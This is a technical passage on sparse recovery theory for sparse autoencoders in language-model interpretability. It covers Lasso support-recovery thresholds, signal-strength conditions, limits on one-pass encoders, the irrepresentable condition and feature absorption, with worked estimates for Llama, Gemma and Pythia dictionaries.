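Coherence and restricted isometry give guarantees for every possible support, but at realistic sizes they cover only a few active latents. A researcher might settle for a method that very probably finds the right support when the atoms point in random directions. Whether this is possible depends on how many features are active, how strong the weakest one is, and how much noise there is, and statisticians know the conditions fairly precisely.

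### A threshold for the Lasso

The sharpest result is a theorem that Wainwright circulated in 2006 and published in 2009. Suppose that the entries of the dictionary are independent Gaussian numbers and the noise is Gaussian too. As the problem grows, the chance that the Lasso finds exactly the right support tends to 1 if d exceeds

2k log(m − k) + k + 1

by any fixed proportion, and tends to 0 if d falls short by any fixed proportion. (Logarithms here are natural.) Below the threshold no choice of penalty helps. Above it, success also requires a suitable penalty and coefficients that are not too small.

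The formula comes from the Lasso's shrinkage. The Lasso keeps an inactive atom out only if the atom's inner product with the residual, the unexplained part of the activation, stays below the penalty λ. Even without noise there is a residual, because the Lasso shrinks each active coefficient by about λ. This residual is a sum of the k active atoms with weights of about λ. Its inner product with a random inactive atom is roughly Gaussian, with a standard deviation of λ√(k/(d − k)). The largest of m − k such inner products is about √(2 log(m − k)) standard deviations, which is below λ when d − k is greater than 2k log(m − k). The penalty λ cancels from this condition, so changing it does not move the threshold.

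Wainwright simulated problems with 128, 256 and 512 candidate variables, running 200 trials at each setting. The success rate rose steeply from zero around the predicted number of observations, and the rise was steeper for larger problems. When the columns are correlated, the theorem gives separate limits for success and failure, and the number of observations that guarantees success is larger.

For the Llama 3.1 8B dictionaries of Chaudhry and colleagues, with d = 4,096 and m = 131,072, the largest k below the threshold is 166. The size of the dictionary matters little because it enters through a logarithm. Counting only the 26,000 or so live latents of the TopK dictionary with 64 active latents raises the limit to 192. The width of the model matters much more:

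| SAEs | d | m | k in training | Largest k below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chaudhry and colleagues | 4,096 | 131,072 | 32 to 128 | 166 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Miller and colleagues | 2,304 | 65,536 | 20 | 99 |
| Pythia-160M, Nelson and colleagues | 768 | 4,096 | 40 | 43 |
| Pythia-70M, Chaudhry and colleagues | 512 | 4,096 | 16 to 128 | 28 |

On the smallest model, common settings of k exceed the number of active features the Lasso could recover from an ideal random dictionary. On the larger models, they are somewhat below that limit, at least when noise is ignored.

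### How strong a feature must be

Suppose we know every active atom except one, along with the known atoms' coefficients. Subtracting their contributions leaves z·v plus noise, where v is the missing atom and z is its coefficient, and we must pick v out of about m candidates. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, the inner product with v is about z, give or take σ. The inner products with the wrong atoms are pure noise (ignoring their small overlaps with v), and the largest is about σ√(2 log m). A feature much weaker than that can't be reliably identified, even when all the other active atoms are known. The requirement that coefficients be at least roughly this large is the minimum signal condition, often called beta-min.

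Chaudhry and colleagues' figures make it possible to put numbers on the condition. With 64 active latents, their TopK SAE explained 58% of the variance of activations scaled to length 1. If the other 42% is noise spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, then σ = √(0.42/4,096), or about 0.0101, and the threshold is about 0.049. The 58% divided among 64 nearly orthogonal latents gives a typical coefficient of √(0.58/64), or about 0.095. (This treats the whole length as variance. Allowing for the mean activation, which the decoder bias supplies, lowers both numbers by about 10% and leaves their ratio unchanged.)

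A typical feature is therefore about twice as strong as it needs to be, which is a thin margin because coefficients vary a lot. If the coefficients followed an exponential distribution with the same average square, about half of the active features would fall below the required 0.049.

The Lasso needs more than this minimum. Noise adds to the shrinkage effect described above, so the penalty must satisfy

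λ² > 2 log(m − k) · [λ²k/(d − k) + σ²(d − k)/d],

and an active coefficient must be larger than roughly λ to survive. The same calculation for all three of the TopK SAEs on Llama gives:

| k | Variance explained | Typical coefficient | Noise threshold | Smallest workable Lasso penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 50.5% | 0.126 | 0.053 | 0.059 |
| 64 | 58.0% | 0.095 | 0.049 | 0.062 |
| 128 | 65.6% | 0.072 | 0.044 | 0.089 |

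At k = 128, a penalty large enough to exclude false atoms would also remove a typical true one, so the Lasso would fail at this noise level even though 128 is below 166.

The latents added at higher k look especially doubtful. Raising k from 64 to 128 explained another 7.6% of the variance, or a coefficient of about 0.034 per added latent, which is below the noise threshold of 0.044. This estimate is rough because the SAEs have different dictionaries and their atoms overlap.

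### Limits for any method

Any method needs a minimum signal strength to recover the support reliably, not only the Lasso. Wainwright (2007), in *Information-theoretic limits on sparsity recovery in the high-dimensional and noisy setting*, proved this for random Gaussian dictionaries, regardless of computing time. Converted to atoms of length 1, his results show that no method is reliable if the smallest coefficient is below a constant times σ√(log(m/k)). The best method is best-subset selection, which searches all supports of size k. It succeeds if d exceeds a constant times k log(m/k) and the smallest coefficient exceeds a (different) constant times σ√(log(m − k)).

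Whether exhaustive search needs fewer observations than the Lasso depends on how k grows with m. If k is a fixed fraction of m, exhaustive search can succeed with a number of observations proportional to m, but the Lasso cannot. If k is a vanishing fraction of m, the two usually need the same order of observations when the smallest coefficients are only just detectable. Dictionaries are much closer to the second case, since 64 active features out of 131,072 is 0.05%. A better solver might therefore reduce the number of observations needed by a constant factor, but probably not by more.

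The constants in these theorems are unspecified, but channel capacity gives a number for the Llama example. With Gaussian noise and 58% signal, an activation of 4,096 dimensions can carry at most (4,096/2)·log₂(1/0.42) bits about its code, or about 2,560. Identifying a support of 64 atoms out of 131,072 takes 792 bits, which is within that limit. Identifying a support of 245 atoms takes more than 2,560, so with this much noise no method and no dictionary could reliably identify supports that large. This assumes that all supports are equally likely. Some combinations are far more common than others in real text, which lowers the number of bits needed, but only a method that uses those regularities can benefit.

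### What the residual contains

All of these calculations treat the residual as independent noise, spread evenly over directions. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how predictable the residuals of published SAEs are. They used Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 activations and evaluated them on another 97,000.

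One regression predicted the residual vector from the activation and explained 15% to 72% of the residual's variance. The residual is part of the activation, which weakens this result as evidence against independent noise. If signal and noise were independent and both spread evenly, and noise made up 42% of the variance, the best linear prediction would still explain 42% of the noise.

The residual's size is much harder to explain as independent noise. The squared length of Gaussian noise in thousands of dimensions barely varies between tokens, and that variation has no linear relation to the activation. But in most of the SAEs, a linear function of the activation explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the residual's squared length (less in the first and last few layers). Larger and smaller SAEs also had large errors on mostly the same tokens. A sum of nearly orthogonal features would produce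 these patterns, so Engels and colleagues infer that the residual includes features the SAE has not learned.

Nonlinear error is the part of the residual that the activation does not linearly predict. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, its share of total variance stayed roughly constant as SAEs grew wider at a fixed L0. It also seems to contain fewer missing features than the linear part. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of its variance unexplained, against 54% for one trained on the linear part, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. These differences are small, so they suggest a division into two kinds of error, but not a clean one. Both kinds harmed the language model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

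Other experiments suggest that residuals have structure. Engels and colleagues cite Gurnee's 2024 finding that replacing activations with SAE reconstructions increases a model's loss more than random changes of the same size. In follow-up work, the excess disappeared when the random change pointed along the difference between two real activations. So an SAE's errors seem to lie in directions along which activations vary, whereas isotropic noise mostly lies outside them.

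The selection threshold of 0.049 is therefore at best an average. It is higher on tokens with large residuals and for atoms that lie in directions where the residual concentrates. Suppose half of the Llama residual were confined to 400 dimensions. The threshold for an atom within those dimensions would be about 0.11, more than the typical coefficient, while the threshold for atoms elsewhere would fall below 0.049. A feature missing from the dictionary can also activate a similar atom every time the feature occurs. This error is systematic, so averaging over more text doesn't remove it.

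### One pass through an encoder

The Lasso and exhaustive search can test a candidate atom against the others before accepting it, whereas a standard SAE encoder has only one pass. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calculates how many more dimensions this restriction requires. The paper's criterion is that every feature value, between −1 and 1, can be read off with an error below ε for every k-sparse code. With a nonlinear solver such as L1 minimisation, dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) are enough. A linear readout needs at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k) dimensions, and a number proportional to k² log m is enough. For k = 64 and m = 131,072, ignoring constants, k log(m/k) is about 490 and k² log m is about 48,000.

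The difference comes from interference. Direction aⱼ represents feature j, and direction bᵢ is used to read feature i. The readout of feature i is the sum of zⱼ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ over the active features j, and every term with j ≠ i is an error. If each unwanted inner product is at most ε/k, then k of them add up to at most ε. Random directions in d dimensions have inner products of at most about √(log m / d), up to a constant, so d must be about k² log m/ε². For random atoms at the Llama scale, k can be about 5 when ε is 0.5, the same as under the coherence guarantee.

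The proof that a cleverer choice of directions can't do much better has three steps:

1. The m × m table of inner products ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ has rank at most d, and its diagonal entries are close to 1. A theorem by Alon implies that such a table must have a large off-diagonal entry if d is too small. This applies to every sufficiently large subset of the features, so each such subset contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
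2. Draw a graph with a line between every two features that interfere this much. No large set of features is free of lines, and by Turán's theorem a graph like that must have many lines.
3. Some feature therefore has at least 2k others interfering with its readout. At least k of them push it in the same direction, and an input that activates those k together produces an error greater than ε.

The lower bound assumes that ε exceeds k^(3/2)·√(5/m). With m = 131,072 and ε = 0.5, this holds only for k ≤ 18, so the formal result doesn't strictly cover the sparsities used on Llama.

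Garg and colleagues also show that adding a bias and an activation function to each readout does not significantly increase the number of features, since a fixed cut-off on a linear readout is still a linear classifier. ReLU and JumpReLU encoders have this form. A TopK encoder's cut-off varies between tokens, but the encoder still ranks latents by the same contaminated inner products.

However, the direction used to read a feature can differ from the direction that represents it. The directions that represent "cat" and "happy" can overlap heavily, and a linear encoder can still read both features perfectly if the direction that reads each one is orthogonal to the direction that represents the other. So strong overlap between atoms does not by itself prove that a linear encoder must confuse the features.

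Shi and colleagues give an example that seems to contradict the claim about activation functions, but they measure recovery differently from Garg and colleagues. When two features share a single dimension, a ReLU readout recovers almost all of the variance of both as they become rarer, whereas any linear readout loses at least half. This score is an average over inputs, and rare features are hardly ever active together. Garg and colleagues require success on every input, including combinations of features that may never occur.

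Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, analyses the less demanding case. He fixes one support and draws the atoms at random. The interference on an atom is then a sum of k terms with random signs, each about 1/√d in size or smaller, and these mostly cancel. The sum grows like √k instead of k, so a dimension proportional to k log m is enough. Without noise, his explicit condition is

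d ≥ (2k/ε²)·log(2m/δ),

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the Llama dimensions satisfy this up to k = 29. The bound is conservative, and using a Gaussian approximation for the interference gives about 35. Vompa compared such an approximation with simulations of 40,000 trials per setting, and it predicted the failure rate closely wherever failures were rare.

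The figure of 29 is optimistic for a real SAE. Features in text do not occur in random combinations, and related ones such as "Christmas" and "December" may have similar directions, so their interference may not cancel. The calculation also leaves out noise. If the tolerance is half of a typical coefficient, the noise threshold of 0.049 in the Llama example uses up all of it.

The disadvantage of a single pass can also be expressed as a signal threshold. The whole activation, including the part due to active features, acts as noise in its inner product with an inactive atom. If the atoms are random and the activation has length 1 in 4,096 dimensions, this inner product is typically about 1/64 in size, and the largest among 131,072 atoms is about 0.076. Features with coefficients between 0.049 and 0.076 might therefore be detectable in principle but would be lost in a single pass. A trained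 encoder can reduce the interference for combinations of features that occur often, so this threshold is a benchmark and not a measurement of any SAE.

### Encoders that take several steps

The amortisation gap is the difference between the code an encoder produces and the best sparse code for the same dictionary. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) states that this gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every activation. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a one-pass encoder can't do this when k is at least 2 and m exceeds d, even if the sparse codes are unique.

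A ReLU encoder cannot recover every code exactly if the dictionary has more atoms (m) than the activations have dimensions (d) and every pair of latents can be active together. Suppose it could, and consider tokens on which latents i and j are both active. The output for i must equal zᵢ whatever the value of zⱼ, so encoder direction i must have an inner product of 1 with atom i and 0 with atom j. Since this holds for every pair, the product of the encoder matrix and the dictionary is the m × m identity matrix, which has rank m. But the product has rank at most d, which is less than m.

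The theorem proves that the gap exists but doesn't show that it is large, and it applies to encoders that must handle all sparse codes. Earlier recovery results for ReLU autoencoders don't conflict with it because they cover narrower conditions. In small synthetic problems, such as 16 features in 8 dimensions with 3 active, O'Neill and colleagues found that more expressive encoders inferred codes substantially better with little extra computation.

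Matching pursuit is a simple way to give an encoder more steps. It works like OMP but doesn't refit the coefficients. It subtracts each chosen atom's contribution before choosing the next, so the strongest features interfere much less with later ones. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) introduced MP-SAE, an SAE built around this procedure. On synthetic features arranged in a tree, where parents are orthogonal to children but siblings overlap, MP-SAE reproduced both relationships and the one-pass SAEs did not.

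A companion paper, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025), used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. With dictionaries of 1,000 atoms, MP-SAE reconstructed the images better than four one-pass designs at every sparsity tested. Its dictionary was more coherent than theirs, but the atoms it selected for any one image were less coherent than the atoms they selected. Among the one-pass designs, those with more coherent dictionaries also selected more coherent atoms. These results fit the idea that one-pass encoders push training towards nearly orthogonal atoms, whether or not the underlying features are.

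Vompa's IHT-SAE uses iterative hard thresholding. It starts from a TopK code, computes the residual, corrects all the coefficients at once, keeps the k largest and repeats. He compared it with MP-SAE on the language model Qwen3-4B and the vision model CLIP, using 32 active latents and three training runs for each design. The loss increase in the table is how much the model's prediction loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

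| Encoder | CLIP, variance explained | CLIP, loss increase | Qwen3-4B, loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, one pass | 70.0% | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 steps | 75.1% | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 steps | 75.8% | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| MP-SAE, 32 steps | 76.2% | 0.020 | 0.041 |

On CLIP, both iterative encoders clearly helped. On Qwen, matching pursuit cut the loss increase by more than half, but 16 steps of hard thresholding made it worse. Vompa attributes this to the distribution of coefficients in Qwen's activations, a few of which are extremely large. Matching pursuit removes these before fitting the smaller ones. These outliers are probably also why every encoder explained about 99.9% of the variance on Qwen, so that metric couldn't distinguish between them.

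These comparisons train a new dictionary with each encoder, so they can't separate the effect of better inference from that of better atoms. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries of Gemma 2 9B SAEs fixed and replaced the encoders with gradient pursuit, a greedy solver, at the same number of active latents. Unexplained variance fell by only 3 to 5%, and the nonlinear error hardly changed. The original encoders therefore appear to reconstruct real activations almost as well as the solver, but they could still be much worse at selecting the right latents. This test also probably favours the original encoders, because the dictionaries were trained to suit one-pass encoders. The multi-step encoder of Nelson and colleagues was nearly perfect on synthetic data but the least reproducible design on Pythia, so more steps may not recover the true codes any better.

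### How many features are active at once

Every threshold above depends on k, and nobody knows its value for a real language model. In classical problems k is an unknown property of the data, but Chaudhry and colleagues point out that in an SAE it is usually a design choice that balances interpretability against reconstruction, so an L0 of 64 is not evidence that the model had 64 features active.

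In the Llama figures, reconstruction is still improving at the highest L0 tested, 128, so they show no plateau that would identify the true k. Each doubling of L0 from 32 to 128 adds about 7.5 percentage points of variance explained. If that pace continued, reaching 90% would take more than 1,000 active latents. The improvement isn't good evidence of more features, because fitting noise could produce most of it. If the 42% of variance left over at k = 64 were pure noise, choosing the 64 best-matching atoms out of 131,072 random ones, separately for each token, would still explain about 7 percentage points of the total variance (5 to 6 if only the live latents are available). The SAE gained 7.6 points when k doubled from 64 to 128. Testing on fresh text wouldn't reveal that the SAE was fitting noise, because the encoder chooses its atoms after seeing each activation.

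The argument that a model can use only features it can read with little computation also suggests a limit on k, the number of features active together. If the next layer reads each feature through a single inner product, Vompa's calculation suggests that interference limits k to tens of features at a width of 4,096, or somewhat more if the model tolerates errors. However, Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out iterative sparse recovery across their layers. A model that did so could use denser combinations of features than any one-pass SAE can decode. We don't know whether language models do this, and Vompa calls the link between his theory and their mechanics speculative.

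If the dictionary is correct and only tens of features are active, a good solver would have a reasonable chance of recovering the stronger ones. With several hundred active features and the noise level of the Llama example, the Lasso would fail even with a perfect random dictionary, as would any other method that doesn't know which features tend to occur together.

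## The irrepresentable condition and the errors of an L1 penalty

Trained atoms do not point in random directions, so thresholds for random dictionaries are only benchmarks. For any particular dictionary and set of active atoms, the irrepresentable condition gives a sharper result. It determines whether the Lasso can select exactly that set, and when the condition fails, it shows which inactive atoms are responsible.

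### Deriving the condition

Take an activation x without noise, and let r be the residual that the Lasso's solution leaves. Raising the coefficient of atom dⱼ by a tiny amount t lowers the squared-error term by t⟨dⱼ, r⟩ and changes the penalty by λt in one direction or the other. At the solution no such change can lower the total, which gives two rules:

- If the Lasso selects atom j, then ⟨dⱼ, r⟩ equals λ times the sign of its coefficient.
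- If it leaves atom j out, then ⟨dⱼ, r⟩ lies between −λ and λ.

Let A be the matrix of truly active atoms and s the list of signs of their true coefficients. Suppose the Lasso selects exactly these atoms, with the right signs. By the first rule, Aᵀr = λs. The residual is also a combination of active atoms, because both x and its reconstruction are. Only one vector meets both requirements, namely r = λu, where

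u = A(AᵀA)⁻¹s.

The second rule then requires ⟨dⱼ, u⟩ to lie between −1 and 1 for every inactive atom. The irrepresentable condition is the strict version:

|⟨dⱼ, u⟩| < 1 for every inactive atom j.

We can call the number ⟨dⱼ, u⟩ the value of atom j. It is also the sum of the coefficients from regressing dⱼ on the active atoms, with each coefficient multiplied by the sign of that active atom's true coefficient. If the value is above 1, the active atoms can approximate atom j too well.

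The condition is also sufficient. If it holds, the code that shrinks the true coefficients by λ(AᵀA)⁻¹s and sets all others to zero satisfies both rules, as long as λ is small enough that no coefficient changes sign. If some inactive atom has a value above 1, that code breaks the second rule whatever λ is, because λ cancels out.

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, named the condition and proved a version with noise. For a fixed set of variables and a growing number of observations, the Lasso finds the right support and signs with probability tending to 1 if all values stay below 1 by a fixed margin, and only if all values are below 1. These two requirements differ only when a value approaches 1 as the number of observations grows, so the condition is usually called "almost necessary and sufficient". Zhao and Yu extended sufficiency to problems with far more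 candidates than observations, but found necessity hard to prove there. Meinshausen and Bühlmann independently published a similar condition in 2006 for a related problem, and Fuchs and Tropp had found closely related conditions in signal processing two years earlier.

The Lasso may predict well even when it selects the wrong variables. *On the conditions used to prove oracle results for the Lasso* (2009) proves that the irrepresentable condition is always stronger than the compatibility condition. The compatibility condition is the weakest of those the paper compares for bounding errors in prediction and in the coefficients.

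With noise, the size of the margin also matters. If the largest value is 1 − η, an inactive atom stays at zero as long as the noise adds less than λη to its inner product with the residual. The noise can add about σ√(2 log m), so a penalty of σ√(2 log m)/η is large enough to keep inactive atoms at zero. Halving η doubles this penalty and the strength a feature needs to stay nonzero after shrinkage.

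Most SAE codes can't be negative, and the condition is then weaker. All signs in s are +1, and an inactive atom with a negative inner product never enters the code, so the second rule loses its lower limit. What remains is

⟨dⱼ, A(AᵀA)⁻¹1⟩ < 1 for every inactive atom j,

where 1 stands for a list of ones. In ordinary regression the signs are unknown, and Zhao and Yu point out that the condition must then hold for every combination of them. A nonnegative code has only one combination to check.

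### An atom that combines two others

Suppose two orthogonal atoms v₁ and v₂ are each active with strength 1, and the dictionary also holds their normalised sum, c = (v₁ + v₂)/√2. Since the active atoms are orthogonal, u is v₁ + v₂, and the value for c is ⟨c, v₁ + v₂⟩ = √2, or about 1.41. This is greater than 1, so the condition fails.

The true code has L1 norm 1 + 1 = 2, but the activation also equals √2·c, which has L1 norm √2. So for any λ below √2, the Lasso selects c alone, with coefficient √2 − λ. The residual is then λc, whose inner product with v₁ and v₂ is λ/√2, below the threshold of λ that either atom needs to enter. The Lasso therefore makes three errors on one activation, missing both true atoms and adding a false one.

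If the atoms v₁ and v₂ are both active with positive coefficients, any positive mixture of them violates the condition, even an uneven one. The atom cos θ·v₁ + sin θ·v₂ has the value cos θ + sin θ, which exceeds 1 for every θ strictly between 0° and 90°.

If the strengths differ, the L1 penalty can choose the wrong code even when it is no sparser than the right one. The true code for the activation 2v₁ + v₂ has an L1 norm of 3, but the activation also equals √2·c + v₁, a code with an L1 norm of about 2.41. Both codes have two active latents, so a method that only counts active latents would not distinguish them, whereas the Lasso (with a small penalty) replaces v₂ with c. At equal strengths, the composite code is sparser, so best-subset selection makes the same mistake as the Lasso.

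With more active atoms, a much smaller overlap with each can violate the condition. Gauraha and Parui (2016), in *Constraints and Conditions*, give an example with four orthogonal active variables and a fifth that has the same correlation ρ with each. The condition's value for the fifth variable is 4ρ, so it requires ρ < ¼, although ρ can be as large as ½, where the fifth variable is an exact combination of the others. With 64 active atoms the limit falls to 1/64, or about 0.016, which is the typical size of the inner product of two random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Random overlaps differ in sign and mostly cancel, but an atom that overlaps this slightly with all 64 active atoms, with the same sign, violates the condition. Coherence compares atoms only one pair at a time, so it can't reveal such an atom.

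### Feature absorption

Training can favor composite atoms because many features of language form hierarchies. The token "short", for example, always starts with S, so an SAE with separate latents for "short" and "starts with S" needs both on that token. If the "short" latent's atom combines the two directions, the "starts with S" latent can stay at zero. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this feature absorption. The "starts with S" latent still activates on most words that begin with S, so it looks like a reliable detector, but it fails to activate on words where a more specific latent already includes its direction.

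They prove that an L1 penalty rewards absorption. Let f₁ and f₂ be orthogonal directions for the general and the specific feature, both with strength 1, where f₂ occurs only together with f₁. Give the specific latent the decoder column f₂ + δf₁, and let the encoder reduce the general latent to 1 − δ whenever f₂ is present. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ between 0 and 1, because

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂.

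The L1 penalty on a token with both features falls from 2 to 1 as δ rises from 0 to 1, while the penalty on tokens with only the general feature stays the same. So absorption lowers the total penalty if the specific feature ever occurs.

A weakness of the proof is that the column f₂ + δf₁ grows to length √2, whereas L1 training normally keeps atoms at length 1. The conclusion still holds when the column is rescaled to length 1. The L1 penalty is then 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily from 2 to √2 as δ rises from 0 to 1. These are the two penalties in the composite-atom example.

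The irrepresentable condition concerns selection from a fixed dictionary, which in that example contained v₁, v₂ and c. But absorption happens while the SAE is learning its dictionary, and the finished dictionary may have no separate atom for f₂. In that case, even a better encoder for that dictionary can't recover the correct code.

Chanin and colleagues first tested the argument on synthetic data with four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then made one feature (the specific one) occur only with another (the general one), without changing how often either occurred. The SAE learned the composite atom for the specific feature and left the general latent at zero whenever the specific one was active. The two independent features were unaffected.

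Absorption was partial when the setup was relaxed. In one variant, the general feature's strength varied. When both features had strength 1, the specific latent's activation was 1.27 and the general latent's was only 0.22. This implies that the composite atom supplied about 0.78 of the general feature and the general latent supplied the rest. When the general feature's strength fell to 0.75, the composite atom supplied all of it and the general latent was zero. In another variant, the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. The general latent still fell from 1.00 to 0.67 when both were present, so absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy.

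Replacing the L1 penalty does not remove the problem. A batch TopK SAE, which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs, also showed clear absorption on a synthetic problem with 12 features. It merged two features, which freed a latent for something else. Its k of 2 was slightly below the true average of 2.14 active features, which probably also encouraged merging.

Chanin and colleagues tested a real model, Gemma 2 2B, using the published Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. They prompted the model for the first letter of a word, a task where the correct label is never in doubt. For each letter, they trained a linear classifier on the activations and looked for the SAE latent that matched it best. None of the SAEs did as well as the classifiers. In SAEs with few active latents, the letter latents tended to be right when active but missed many words.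 In SAEs with many active latents, they tended to catch most of the words but were often active on the wrong ones.

Their main case is a latent in layer 3 that detects words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is best). It is inactive on "short", where a latent specific to that word is active instead. The atom of the "short" latent has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the classifier's S direction, about a fifth of the main S latent's. But its activation is about five times as large, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction to what the main S latent contributes when active.

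To check whether the model relies on this contribution, they set latents to zero one at a time and measured how the correct letter's score changed relative to the average score of the wrong letters. Zeroing the "short" latent had an effect of more than 6, and no other latent's effect reached 0.5. When they removed the S direction from the "short" latent's atom before zeroing the latent, the effect disappeared. So the model was using the information that "short" starts with S, and the SAE had stored it in the wrong latent.

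A harmful composite can be lopsided, as the similarity of 0.12 shows. If the S direction and the rest of the "short" atom were two separate orthogonal atoms, representing the composite would have an L1 penalty of 0.12 + 0.99 = 1.11. Merging them into one atom would lower that penalty by only about 10%, but it would also remove one active latent, and the JumpReLU SAEs in Gemma Scope penalize the number of active latents.

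The paper's absorption rate counts similar cases automatically. A word counts as a case of absorption if the classifier gets it right, all the main latents for the letter are inactive, and the latent with the largest effect on the answer leads the next by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the letter's direction. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including L1 SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and both L1 and TopK SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B. Wider and sparser SAEs had higher rates. The measure is conservative because it misses partial absorption and cases where several latents share the general feature. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, where the model has already moved the letter information to another token.

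First letters are an extreme case, because a word's identity completely determines its first letter. It is less clear how often absorption affects looser relations, such as that between deception and a particular kind of lie, although the 95% experiment suggests that it would at least weaken the general latent. When a researcher uses a "starts with S" latent as a detector, its activation is fairly good evidence that the feature is present, but its inactivity is poor evidence that the feature is absent.

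### Overcompleteness is not the cause

Chaudhry and colleagues claim, much more broadly, that the irrepresentable condition "is necessarily violated" in overcomplete language model dictionaries. If they are right, the theory could never support an L1 SAE's selections.

Random atoms provide a simple test, because they are overcomplete but have no other structure. The calculation behind Wainwright's threshold puts the largest value among the inactive atoms at about √(2k log(m − k)/(d − k)), and the threshold is the point where this reaches 1. For the two dictionary sizes that Chaudhry and colleagues trained, the largest values are:

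| Random atoms at the size of | Atoms per dimension | k = 16 | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B dictionary | 32 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Pythia-70M dictionary | 8 | 0.73 | 1.05 | 1.54 | 2.35 |

The Llama-sized dictionary satisfies the condition at every k in the table, while the Pythia-sized one fails once k reaches about 32, even though the Llama-sized dictionary is four times as overcomplete. The difference comes from the width of the models, which is 4,096 dimensions for Llama and 512 for Pythia.

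The claim is more defensible if the condition must hold for every possible support. Choosing the 64 atoms most aligned with a given inactive atom could push that atom's value to about 3, even in the random Llama-sized dictionary. But a typical support gives a much smaller value, and for interpretability only the supports that occur on real text matter.

Chaudhry and colleagues' own explanation is that features in language models are highly collinear. Their synthetic experiment used 1,024 atoms in 256 dimensions, with 16 active at a time. When the atoms were independent, all the SAE designs worked reasonably well. When the atoms shared a strong common component, with a coherence parameter of 0.9, a TopK SAE with 16 active latents ended up with 97.7% of its latents dead. The degree of overcompleteness was the same in both cases, so the results fit collinearity better than overcompleteness as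 an explanation. However, the experiment measured training failures and did not test the irrepresentable condition itself.

Strong correlation doesn't always violate the condition. Zhao and Yu consider variables that all have the same positive correlation r with one another. An inactive atom's value is then kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), which is below 1 whenever r is. With r = 0.9 and k = 16, it is 0.993. The condition holds, but the margin is only 0.007, so the safe penalty is about 145 times the noise threshold, which is too large to be useful in practice. An inactive atom violates the condition if its overlap with each active atom exceeds r, the active atoms' overlap with one another, by more than (1 − r)/k, as happens with composite atoms. Meinshausen and Yu (2008), in *Lasso-Type Recovery of Sparse Representations for High-Dimensional Data*, also warn that the condition is easy to violate when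 variables are highly correlated.

Chaudhry and colleagues found near-copies of atoms in their trained dictionaries, but these are a milder problem than they appear. Suppose an inactive atom has an inner product of 0.99 with one active atom, and the other 63 active atoms point in random directions. Its value is then 0.99 plus a small random contribution, and at the Llama scale it exceeds 1 on about 29% of tokens where the copied atom is active. This falls to about 3% for an inner product of 0.9, and to practically zero for 0.44, the highest 90th percentile among the Llama dictionaries. We therefore can't tell from pairwise coherence whether the condition fails on real tokens.

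A direct measurement could show whether the supports of a trained SAE violate the irrepresentable condition, but nobody seems to have published one. Chaudhry and colleagues state the violation as a fact and report coherence and related statistics. Nelson and colleagues came closer by checking groups of latents that compete on the same token, but their score averages squared inner products, so it can miss many small overlaps that add up in one direction. The direct calculation solves a system of k equations for each token to find u, then multiplies u by the transposed dictionary. At k = 64, this takes about as much compute as one pass through the encoder.

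The result would need careful interpretation, because an SAE's supports are not necessarily the true ones. Suppose absorption has left a dictionary with f₁ and (f₁ + f₂)/√2. On the token "short", only the composite latent is active. The condition's value for f₁ is then 0.71, well below the limit of 1, so the condition holds even though the latent for f₁ is wrongly inactive. A high rate of violations would mean that the Lasso could not reproduce the SAE's own codes, but a low rate would not rule out absorption.

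### What the Lasso still gets right

When the condition fails, the Lasso can't select exactly the right atoms, but its errors may be small. For example, we can replace the exact composite with an atom that has an inner product of 0.6 with both v₁ and v₂ and otherwise points in a new direction. The inner products sum to 1.2, above the condition's limit of 1, so the condition fails. For the activation v₁ + v₂ and λ = 0.1, the Lasso returns coefficients of 0.86 for each true atom and 0.07 for the false one. The Lasso selects the false atom at every penalty that keeps the true ones, but reducing λ shrinks the false atom's coefficient proportionally.

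The Gauss-Lasso, a two-stage method analysed in *Model Selection for High-Dimensional Regression under the Generalized Irrepresentability Condition* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2013), can repair such errors. It runs the Lasso, refits the selected variables by ordinary least squares without a penalty, and keeps the k largest coefficients. In the example, refitting returns exactly (1, 1, 0), so the false atom drops out.

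Their generalised condition applies to the set T that the Lasso would select without noise as λ approaches zero, including any false variables. For each variable outside T, a value computed from T and the signs of the Lasso's own coefficients must be below 1 by a fixed margin. The optimality rules already guarantee that these values are at most 1, so the condition adds only the margin and is a much weaker assumption than the original.

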